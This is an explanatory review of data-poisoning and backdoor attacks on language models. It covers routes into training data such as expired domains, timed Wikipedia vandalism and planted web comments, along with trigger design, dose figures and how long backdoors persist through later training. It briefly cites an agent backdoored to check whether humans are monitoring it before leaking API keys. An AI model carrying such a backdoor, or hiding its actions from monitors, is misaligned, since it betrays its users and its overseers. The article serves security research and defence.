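# Data poisoning of large language models: what attackers could gain from propaganda, backdoors and sabotage

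## What is data poisoning, and where can an attacker reach a language model's training data?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The developer, unaware of the tampering, then trains the model on that data. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mostly on text from the public web, more than any staff could read, and on much smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings. Much of this data comes from people the developer doesn't know.

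Researchers were poisoning classifiers simpler than today's language models by 2012, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from work on image recognition. That vocabulary has not carried over well to language models, according to Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. For instance, some researchers use "stealthiness" for poison that is hard to detect, and others use it for poison that is small in amount.

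### The basic terms

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack using an imaginary animal called the wag, which can also illustrate the definitions here. Suppose a prankster writes 500 web pages that describe the wag as a real animal that lives in African jungles, and a developer collects them in a training corpus of ten million pages. The 500 pages are the poison, and the poisoning rate is 500 in ten million, or 0.005%. Researchers often count tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) instead of pages, which gives a different rate if the poisoned pages are longer or shorter than average.

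If the trained model describes the wag as real to anyone who asks, the prankster has achieved belief manipulation, which needs no special cue. A different set of pages might train the model to describe the wag as real only when the question also mentions chess. The mention of chess is a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. To measure the backdoor, a researcher could ask the model 200 questions that mention both wags and chess. If 150 of the answers treat the animal as real, the attack success rate is 75%. The researcher also needs to ask about wags without mentioning chess, because a model that always described wags as real would do just as well on the first test without having a backdoor. Attackers also care about how well the model does on ordinary inputs, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance, because a visible drop would expose the attack.

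### Who supplies the data at each stage

A developer begins with pre-training, in which the model processes a vast body of text and learns to predict each next token. It learns through repeated small corrections to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of the text comes from web crawls, mainly Common Crawl, which regularly publishes snapshots of web pages. Website owners, Wikipedia editors and people who post comments online therefore all supply training data, and any of them could tamper with it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that nothing stops a person from putting a billion tokens of arbitrary text on their own site, and that checking such corpora document by document is virtually impossible.

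A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers correct this in post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on example conversations that show good answers. Contractors and employees write these examples, and developers can also take them from published datasets. A dishonest contractor or dataset publisher could therefore add poisoned examples, and a careless data vendor could let them through. Zhang and colleagues consider poisoning more potent in post-training than in pre-training, but harder to carry out because companies often check their own post-training data by hand.

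Smaller organisations, which start from somebody else's model, may have less protection. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes the common case, in which a practitioner downloads a public dataset and an open model, then fine-tunes the model on the dataset. An attacker only needs to upload a poisoned version of either and wait for someone to use it. Hugging Face, the main public repository for both, hosted over 100,000 datasets when Fendley and colleagues wrote their review. Customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model on their own examples also control all of that training data. But they normally get a private copy of the model, so their poison reaches other people only if they let others use that copy.

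Next come preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In reinforcement learning the chatbot then generates answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores. Human judgements enter this last step only by way of the reward model, which is why a dishonest annotator could matter out of proportion to the number of pairs he or she marks. (Some developers leave out the reward model and train on the pairs directly.)

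Ordinary users also supply training data. According to Hillel and colleagues, providers periodically update their models using ratings from both users and paid annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes one such system, built on conversations with Meta's AI chatbot. Users could press and hold an answer to give it a "love" reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on those reactions without major filtering, deliberately keeping adversarial examples. They used it alongside two other reward models, one trained on expert annotators' preferences and one for safety. The rarity of reactions helps an attacker, because a few thousand malicious ones make up a far larger share of the reactions than of the messages.

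*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after only 16 hours online because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. Updating a model periodically instead of continuously at least leaves time for checks before users' behavior changes the model.

A user who can only rate answers cannot write the poison directly. Hillel and colleagues therefore asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvoted the answer whenever it gave the false one. They simulated this on a small open model with seven billion parameters, using 2,000 rated examples, a tenth of them malicious. In multiple-choice questions, the rate at which the model picked the false description of the wag rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question itself. When asked simply what a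 wag is, however, the model reverted to its earlier answer. Even with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the falsehood, and no provider would knowingly train on ratings half of which came from one saboteur. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that attackers can plant invented facts this way than that doing so is useful. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers when only a tenth of the examples were malicious.

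### The four parts of a threat model

Whether a model can be poisoned depends a great deal on who the attacker is. Security researchers describe the attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can tamper with, and how the attacker would benefit from a successful attack.

An attacker might want to spread a claim, make the model useless on some subject or create a way around its safety training. The attacker's access varies widely between experiments. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could insert documents of any content into the pre-training corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens (a billion in every trillion), but who could not control the order in which the model met them or influence post-training. The attacker in the wag experiment chose only prompts and ratings. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know the model's architecture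 or the format in which the developer would lay out conversations. Experiments that grant an attacker more than this can still be informative, but their success rates apply to an insider.

What the attacker gains gets the least attention. Fendley and colleagues sort the literature by six measures of an attack and four features of its design, and none of the ten covers the attacker's gain. Yet whether a threat is plausible often depends on it. The belief-manipulation version of the wag attack benefits the attacker whenever any user asks the question, so a printer manufacturer that wanted a chatbot to recommend its printers could plant the text and do nothing more. The chess backdoor version benefits the attacker only when chess comes up in a conversation, which the attacker must arrange or leave to luck. Someone who wants to use a backdoor to steal a company's confidential prompt must later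 send the trigger to that company's deployed model, perhaps a year or more after planting the poison, without knowing whether the poison survived.

### What access cost in 2023

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that attackers could tamper with training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get chosen material into a real dataset. Its measurements, from 2022 and 2023, are now out of date, but later work on access still builds on them.

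The first route Carlini and colleagues describe is through expired domains. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, maintainers of the largest captioned-image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some website owners let their domains expire after the list is made, and anyone can then buy the domain and serve a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different things. They found that about $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. Older datasets were more vulnerable, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

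The researchers bought several domains for each of ten datasets, served nothing harmful from them, and monitored requests for the missing images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

The second route matters more for language models. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers who want its text use the complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a bad edit is live when the copying software reaches the article, it stays in that published copy permanently. At the time of the study, the software copied English Wikipedia articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles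 to within about half an hour. They also found from the public edit history that roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. From the timing of copying and reversions, they estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a published copy. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from under 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%.

They made no edits themselves, and they concede that rate limits and bans would probably stop anyone from coming near these totals. Still, the 6.5% has had a long afterlife. Zhang and colleagues used it to argue that their budget of 0.1% was within an outsider's reach. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pre-training data for OLMo, a fully open language model, so the sum is

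0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028,

or about 0.28% of the whole corpus (they print 0.27%). This is nearly three times the budget, but it is best read as a ceiling. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of *articles* in which an edit would survive, whereas the multiplication treats it as a share of *text*, as though the attacker replaced each article from first word to last. Somebody who added one paragraph to each would control far less. And such an attacker would have to vandalise hundreds of thousands of articles in about a day without any administrator noticing the pattern.

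### How collection has changed since

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers before publishing, and some of them acted. Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change if a single byte of the file changes, so downloaders can reject altered pictures. The popular download tool added an option to check them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such protection. One reason for the reluctance is that the check also rejects harmless changes, and websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprint. A user who insisted on the check would have lost most of the dataset to guard against an attack that might not have been happening. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles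 in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators had caught up. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness.

The bigger change is in what goes into a corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) looked at Dolma 3, a recent open corpus and a successor to the one in the calculation above. Wikipedia is only 0.067% of its documents, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. (The 0.067% counts documents and the older 4.3% measures data, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) Two other leading open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, consist entirely of Common Crawl. An attacker today would want a way to get text onto the ordinary web, and would also need that text to survive the processing developers now apply: software that extracts a page's main text, then rules against spam-like documents, a language check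 and a classifier that scores quality.

An attacker can reach training data through public comment sections. Graf and colleagues scanned about 182,000 crawled pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own saved copies, they replaced those comments with planted texts averaging under 40 words, then ran everything through Dolma 3's published pipeline. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of these then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus. That chance is low, but automated commenting is cheap, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with model size. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250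 poisoned documents into the corpus.

Graf and colleagues stress that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes. This comparison makes the attack look somewhat larger than it is, because the planted text is only a sentence or two at the bottom of each page, while Wikipedia contributes whole articles. Their count of open comment sections may also be too high, because a saved page does not show whether the site blocks bots. Companies with private pipelines may filter differently, but the filters the researchers tested judge each document as a whole, so whether a planted comment gets through depends on the page above it. Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's pages, but the planted content never reached the extracted text. Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed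 gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about the world kept their meaning.

### Live search and altered weights

People often use the term "data poisoning" for two attacks that do not touch training data. In the first, an attacker plants a false page for a chatbot's web search to find. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, and the software gives the model the pages it finds along with the question, so a false page can influence the answer without changing the model. The effect can begin as soon as the search engine has indexed the page, and it ends when the page drops out of the results. In the second attack, prompt injection, the page contains instructions for the model instead of claims for the reader. Poisoned training data can take effect only after a new model is trained on it, which may never happen, but if the attack succeeds,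 the effect is in the model's weights and remains after the page is taken down. An observer who sees a chatbot repeat a planted claim therefore needs to know whether search was switched on before calling it data poisoning.

The confusion between training data and retrieved documents also appears in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks from a non-profit software security foundation. It groups pre-training data, fine-tuning data and "embedding data" together. Many retrieval systems store documents as embeddings, a numerical form, so this grouping can include documents that a model looks up but never trains on. An attacker could also combine poisoned training data with retrieved documents. Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher who plants a backdoor during pre-training and later puts the trigger on its own web pages, so that any chatbot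 retrieving them produces gibberish.

In the other attack, someone with a copy of a model edits its parameters, or retrains it with a procedure of their own design, and uploads the result under an innocent name. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, in which the victim does the training. Zhou and colleagues class such editing under "pre-training phase attacks", a label that could be mistaken for the poisoning of web-crawled data. Unlike someone who poisons training data, an attacker who edits weights can test the backdoor before releasing it and has no filter to get past, but must persuade people to download that particular file. A company that trains its own model from scratch avoids this attack, but its training data can still be poisoned.

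## How do these attacks differ from backdoors in image models?

Most research on backdoors grew out of work on image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Two papers from 2017 provided the basic experiment and two scenarios for who might use it. The networks they attacked are now outdated, but researchers applied the methods to language models and kept some assumptions that fit language models badly.

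### How a mark on a picture becomes a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the copy's label, so that a marked 1 might be labelled 5. Then they trained the network on the original images and the marked copies.

The shape of the digit predicts the label on the unmarked images, but on the marked copies it points to the wrong answer, and the pixel predicts the attacker's label instead. The network can reduce its errors on both groups only by learning both rules, with the pixel overriding the shape. Gu and colleagues put the pixel in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image, so that no unmarked digit would set off the backdoor.

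They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. In every case the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of marked images. Its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a buyer who tested it only on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor.

The researchers then used 8,612 photographs of American road signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, to pictures of stop signs and relabelled the pictures as speed-limit signs. The resulting networks misread 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor was less well hidden than in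 the digit experiment. The network trained with the bomb image was 76.3% accurate on clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for a network trained on clean data, a gap that might have made a careful buyer suspicious.

The attacker in *BadNets* is a company that trains networks for others or offers them for download. It uses poisoned data but also controls the rest of the training, so Fendley and colleagues would call this model poisoning. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only add a few photographs to the training set of a face-recognition system, without knowing the network's design or seeing the other photographs.

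The dataset held about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The simplest attack added five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph under another person's name. In all ten trials, the trained network identified every test image as the second person, but this is a narrow success because the test images were the same photograph with fresh noise. An attack more useful to an attacker makes a particular pair of glasses the trigger, so that anybody who wears them is identified as the target. With 57 poisoned images, this worked about 90% of the time, and other glasses never triggered the backdoor.

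The 57 poisoned images were a tiny share of the 600,000 in the dataset, but all of them were labeled with the target's name. The dataset had fewer than 500 clean photographs per person on average, so more than one in ten images labeled with that name would typically have been poisoned.

Those glasses were digital, pasted neatly onto each face. Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses from five angles, and had to add real photographs to the poison as well as edited ones. With sunglasses, two of the friends fooled the network in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, but the other three still failed in some photographs after 200.

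### Who would profit from a fooled camera?

Chen and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its staff badges with face recognition. An insider on the data-collection team plants poisoned photographs, and later somebody puts on the glasses that trigger the backdoor and walks into rooms reserved for a senior employee. The attacker knows what they can gain from the backdoor, chooses when to use it and personally benefits.

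Gu and colleagues do not explain what an attacker would gain from the road-sign backdoor. A sticker on the sign could send a self-driving car through a junction without stopping, which might kill someone, but somebody who only wanted a crash could cover or remove the sign without first getting a backdoored network into a car.

### From one wrong label to text and actions

A backdoored image classifier can only give a wrong label, whereas a language model can write any text and an agent can also run commands. The road-sign network, for example, could mistake a stop sign for only two other kinds of sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, traces how backdoors went from causing misclassification to unlocking harmful answers and inserting security flaws into code. The survey *Mitigating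 Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent fine-tuned to check whether humans were monitoring its work and, if not, to expose internal API keys, the passwords programs use to access one another.

This freedom makes success harder to define. Chen and colleagues could count how often the network returned the target's name. With text, the count depends on how the researcher questions the model, as it did for the imaginary wag.

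Open-ended output can also expose the attack. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted fixed sentences in three models of seven to eight billion parameters and found that the models produced them with abnormal certainty. Ordinary text has points where several next words are plausible, but the models gave every token in the planted sentence a very high probability. The researchers' detector raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. A classifier outputs a single label, so it has no such sequence to check. The method also depends on the attacker wanting a particular string, and a backdoor that makes a model generally compliant or generally worse at its work can produce different words each time.

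### Who sets off the trigger?

The two image examples already differ in who activates the backdoor. The intruder activates it by wearing the glasses. The person with the Post-it note marks an object and leaves, and the backdoor is activated later, when a stranger's car encounters that object.

Wang and colleagues classify language-model backdoors in a similar way. In attacks "triggered by attacker", the attacker supplies the trigger, for instance to make an agent take a harmful action. In attacks "triggered by user", the trigger is a common word such as a politician's name, and an ordinary, unsuspecting user who types it gets propaganda. The researchers treat the model's provider as the victim of attacker-triggered backdoors and users as the victims of the rest.

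This division is too coarse for judging who benefits, because an attacker can supply a trigger without using the model. Agents read web pages, emails and documents for their users, so anyone who can write text that an agent will read can include a trigger in it. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a backdoor responded to a trigger in the user's request, in material the agent came across or in the agent's own reasoning. An attacker who types the trigger into a chatbot affects only that conversation, while one who plants it in a web page can harm anyone whose agent reads the page. Belief manipulation also needs its own category, because it has no trigger.

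Some triggers are events or circumstances. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to the speaker, also mentions one that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model, and others triggered by short strings scattered through a conversation. Like the user who mentions the politician, a company that fine-tunes a model with the first of these two triggers sets off the backdoor by doing something normal.

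Innocent triggers exist for images too. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of a scene, such as a red car. The attacker relabels some training images that already contain the feature, without altering the images themselves. Probably few people would benefit if a classifier misclassified scenes with red cars, but a propagandist may benefit every time a voter asks a language model about a candidate.

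### A task that the attacker cannot predict

An image model that classifies road signs does one job, so an attacker knows beforehand what inputs and outputs to expect. A language model's task depends on the prompt, and users can word the same task in many ways. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how this affects backdoors.

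The attacker in their study is a dishonest provider who fine-tunes an existing model and offers it to customers. The provider picks one classification task and one answer, for example "negative" for film reviews. The provider wants the model to give that answer whenever the trigger word appears in a review, however the customer has phrased the prompt. The model should also stay accurate on reviews without the trigger and do as well as before on every other task, whereas an attacker who backdoors a road-sign network has only one task to preserve.

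Kandpal and colleagues trained each model on clean and triggered examples in a single prompt format, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. They then tested it with formats that it had not met in the poisoned data. Each test prompt included four worked examples of the task. The attack success rates varied enormously:

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
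|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 answers) | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| News topics (4) | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| Question types (6) | 59% | 37% | 100% |
| Encyclopedia subjects (14) | 2% | 9% | 81% |

Some of the middling figures overstate the backdoor's effect, because models with no backdoor also gave the attacker's answer up to 40% of the time. The attack also harmed translation enough that users would have noticed. After the researchers planted the film-review backdoor in the largest model, its score for translating German into English fell from 28.5 to 11.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

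Kandpal and colleagues conclude from these results and the extra requirements that language models are much harder to backdoor than standard classifiers. They did not train fixed classifiers for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much harder. The difficulty does not look permanent, because the largest model was the most vulnerable on three of the four tasks. Its film-review backdoor worked more than 90% of the time on each of twelve unfamiliar prompts. Prompts that made a model more accurate also tended to make the backdoor more reliable, so a customer who tried several prompts and kept the most accurate would probably have helped the attacker.

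All of these models are tiny by current standards, and none was a chat assistant. Reese and colleagues point to BackdoorLLM, a later benchmark covering several families of language models, whose results suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. Attackers have also moved on from single answers to backdoors meant to work across tasks, such as the universal jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with any harmful request. With this kind of backdoor, the attacker does not have to preserve normal behaviour on every task but one when the trigger is present.

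### Later training can erase the backdoor

Backdoors in image models sometimes had to survive a second round of training. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The backdoor was designed to cause random errors rather than produce one chosen label. On Swedish signs with the trigger, the retrained network was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for a network that had never had a backdoor, so the attack survived only weakly. When the researchers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger before handing over the network, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs also fell. An attacker who could only add training images could not have done this.

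Chen and colleagues tested the opposite order, in which the defender starts with a clean network and trains only its last layer on poisoned data. For one pair of sunglasses, the attacker needed about 230 poisoned images, instead of 57, to succeed more than 90% of the time. But a different trigger, a faint pattern of random dots, became easier to plant.

Language models are trained in several stages, so an attacker has more places to insert poison than with an image model. Poison in the web pages used for pre-training may lose its effect during later stages, but this is less of a risk for an annotator who poisons the final stage.

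Kandpal and colleagues tested how quickly clean training could remove their backdoor. They took the 2.7-billion-parameter model with the film-review backdoor, which had a success rate of 97%, and continued training it on ordinary text. As few as 500 steps were enough, compared with around 400,000 for the original pre-training. Success fell to 6% with a collection of books, the same as for a model that had never had a backdoor, and to 13% with web text. It fell only to 37% with Wikipedia articles, so the choice of clean data mattered. The provider had added this backdoor in a brief fine-tuning run, so the result may not apply to poison present throughout pre-training. Zhang and colleagues found that some effects of pre-training poison last through post-training.

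### Hiding a trigger in readable text

Pixels come in fine gradations, so an image attacker can make a trigger faint. Chen and colleagues did this by mixing the trigger image *k* into an ordinary photograph *x*:

poisoned image = α*k* + (1 − α)*x*.

Here α is the strength of the trigger, between 0 and 1. They blended the sunglasses into the training photographs at α = 0.2, faint enough that a person would struggle to notice them, and then used them at full strength to fool the trained network. Removing the 5% of training images that differed most from the average caught none of the poison in the attacks they checked.

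Attackers can't add a word faintly to a sentence, as they can blend a faint pattern into an image. Early attacks on text mostly used rare words, which a model can easily learn to associate with an outcome because they seldom appear elsewhere. But as *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) points out, inserting a rare word noticeably changes the meaning of the text, which makes detection easier. A defender can delete each word in turn and check whether the rest becomes much more predictable to a language model. Attackers responded with triggers made of ordinary language, such as a biblical style, which can be written without any unusual words. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls words and sentences explicit triggers, and distinguishes them from implicit ones, such as a grammatical structure or writing style.

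Text also has a practical advantage for the attacker, because a word copied from a web page normally reaches the model exactly as the attacker typed it. A camera may catch a pair of glasses from the side or in bad light, which is partly why the real glasses worked unevenly.

Image researchers also distinguish between attacks that change labels and "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned picture still has a correct label and can pass a human check. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as harder and underexplored for text. The distinction makes sense for a dataset of film reviews marked positive or negative, but means little for a web page in a pre-training corpus, which has no label to check. The attacker writes the trigger and then the text that should follow it.

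### Do language-model backdoors matter more?

Wang and colleagues consider the risks from language-model backdoors more severe and more varied than those from misclassification. The possible harms are more varied, but that does not mean poisoning is a sensible way to cause them.

Attackers of image models can instead use adversarial examples, inputs with small, calculated changes that make an honestly trained network get them wrong. These attacks need no access to the training data. Researchers had already fooled road-sign networks with specially designed stickers and face recognition with specially designed glasses. Reese and colleagues add that networks can learn exploitable shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who finds such a shortcut gets something like a backdoor without poisoning the data.

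Both 2017 papers argue that a backdoor is more convenient than an adversarial example. The attacker chooses the trigger freely, so it can be an everyday object that attracts no attention. Chen and colleagues note that the adversarial glasses had to be made for each wearer, while anyone who knows the trigger can wear the ordinary pair. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if defenders learn to stop adversarial examples, because networks are meant to treat certain features specially. These advantages give an insider good reason to plant a backdoor, but they don't much help an outsider who can't reach the training data.

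The same objection applies to someone who wants harmful answers from a chatbot. They could try an ordinary jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safety training) today. A planted backdoor might work more reliably and on every request, but the attacker needs access to training data and has to wait a long time. A backdoor is therefore more useful against models that are harder to jailbreak, and becomes more useful as developers get better at blocking jailbreaks.

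But a jailbreak works only in a conversation that the attacker has joined. A printer manufacturer that wants a chatbot to recommend its printers, or a propagandist who wants it to sway voters, cannot type prompts into other people's conversations. Their closest substitute is to publish a false page for the chatbot to find through live search. Unlike poisoned training data, this works only if search is on and the page ranks well. An attacker who wants to hijack someone else's agent cannot type into the conversation either, but can already use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a page the agent reads. A backdoor is therefore worth the trouble mainly if the model has learned to ignore such instructions.

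Language-model backdoors therefore matter more than image backdoors mainly when the attacker wants to influence other people's conversations. They also affect more people because, as Kandpal and colleagues argue, a few providers train the models on which many applications depend. The insider with the glasses gets into only one company's building, but still has the clearest way to profit of any attacker in this literature.

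The table below groups attackers by who triggers the planted behaviour. For each group, it lists the closest case from image models and an alternative that needs no poisoning.

| Who sets it off | Attackers and what they want | Image counterpart | Alternative without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker, as a user | An annotator who plants a universal jailbreak backdoor, to get harmful answers on demand; a thief who wants a company's confidential prompt | An intruder in the trigger glasses | An ordinary jailbreak |
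| A third party, through text that the model reads | Someone who turns another person's agent against its user, to steal data or run commands; a publisher who wants chatbots to fail on its pages | A Post-it note on a stop sign | Prompt injection |
| An innocent user, by raising a topic or setting a task | A propagandist or seller who wants slanted answers on one subject; a saboteur who wants the model to fail at chosen tasks | A red car in the picture | A false page for live search to find |
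| Nobody, because there is no trigger | A state or company that wants every user to hear its claim; an activist or competitor who wants to damage the model's maker | Poison that lowers a classifier's accuracy on all pictures | For claims, a page for live search to find; for damage, public criticism or a lawsuit |

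## How much poisoned data is needed, and does the effect survive later training?

An attacker who posts poisoned text online must get enough of it into the training corpus, and the effect must survive the developer's post-training. Before 2024, researchers studied such attacks only by poisoning the later stages of training, because training a large language model from scratch is expensive. Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison pre-training and then turn the models into chatbots. Souly and colleagues followed in 2025 with larger models and far less poisoned data. The two groups seem to disagree about how much an attacker needs, since Zhang and colleagues say 0.1% of the corpus and Souly and colleagues say 250 documents.

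### Four attacks with 0.1% of the corpus

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. That is only about 5% of the corpus they drew from, so the models were weak even by 2024 standards. The attacker's 0.1% share was 100 million tokens. The researchers wrote the poison as conversations in the chat formats of five existing models. None of these formats matched the one used by the finished chatbots.

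Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. The researchers called an attack persistent if the poisoned chatbot still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training, so an attack could count as persistent and still fail on most prompts.

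In the denial-of-service attack, the poison taught the models to answer with random characters whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, the researchers added the trigger to ordinary instructions and had a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measure the perplexity of each answer:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N).

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the judging model gives to the answer's N tokens. Sensible text is fairly predictable and scores low. A score above 100, meaning a typical token had a probability below 1%, counted as gibberish. After post-training, some of the poisoned chatbots produced gibberish for every prompt with the trigger but were indistinguishable from clean chatbots on prompts without it.

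The prompt-stealing attack taught the models to repeat everything that came before the trigger, which could include a company's confidential prompt. The researchers scored each answer by the longest sequence of tokens it shared with the prompt in the same order, as a fraction of the prompt's length. They kept the best score from ten answers, since an attacker can ask repeatedly. For comparison, they tried to extract prompts from clean models with a hand-written request. The trigger worked better than the request on the larger models and slightly worse on the smallest. This attack also survived post-training, but an attacker gains only as much as the trigger improves on the hand-written request, which requires no poisoning.

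For belief manipulation, the researchers prepared 50 comparisons between rival products and 50 between facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. They chose the favoured product at random and always favoured the false answer on facts. Each comparison came with 50 differently worded questions, 40 for the poison and 10 for the test. For each test question *x* they had two prepared answers, the attacker's choice *a* and the alternative *b*, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer the higher probability:

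p(*a* | *x*) > p(*b* | *x*).

The poisoned chatbots met this condition more often than clean ones, for products and for facts.

This test is easier to pass than it may look. If a model gives the false answer a probability of one in a million and the true answer one in two million, the attack counts as a success, although the model would almost never write either. The falsehood about the wag also did much better in multiple-choice questions than in open answers. There is some evidence that these chatbots did write what the attacker wanted. In one printed example, the 7-billion-parameter model stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up an area for each. But the attack used a lot of poisoned data. A hundred million tokens shared among at most a hundred comparisons is at least a million tokens for each, so the same few thousand short conversations must have been repeated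 many times.

Only the jailbreak failed. Its poisoned data paired harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier to rate the finished chatbots' replies to a standard set of such requests, and found no consistent evidence that the poisoned chatbots were less safe than clean ones. The trigger did, however, often make the poisoned chatbots lapse into incoherent text. The researchers suspect that their models had too little training to answer dangerous requests coherently. The largest averaged 51% on eight standard tests, against 63% for the fully trained model of the same size. Safety training may therefore have contributed less to the failure than it first appears.

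The researchers then reduced the poisoning rate of the gibberish attack tenfold at a time. At 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%, and at 0.001%, or one million tokens, it still clearly survived post-training. They did not try lower rates for the other attacks, so this result does not show that 0.001% is enough to plant a belief.

### From a share to a number

Larger models normally train on more data, so poisoning a fixed percentage of it takes more poisoned documents as models grow. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and let the percentage fall. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations,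 they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack again aimed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with the rise exceeding 200 by the end of training. Doubling or halving the clean data at a given model size also made little difference.

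The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the sum is

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents. The attacker therefore needs only about 1/600 as many documents as the older assumption implied. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor even though the gap between poisoned documents in its training data averaged a billion tokens of clean text.

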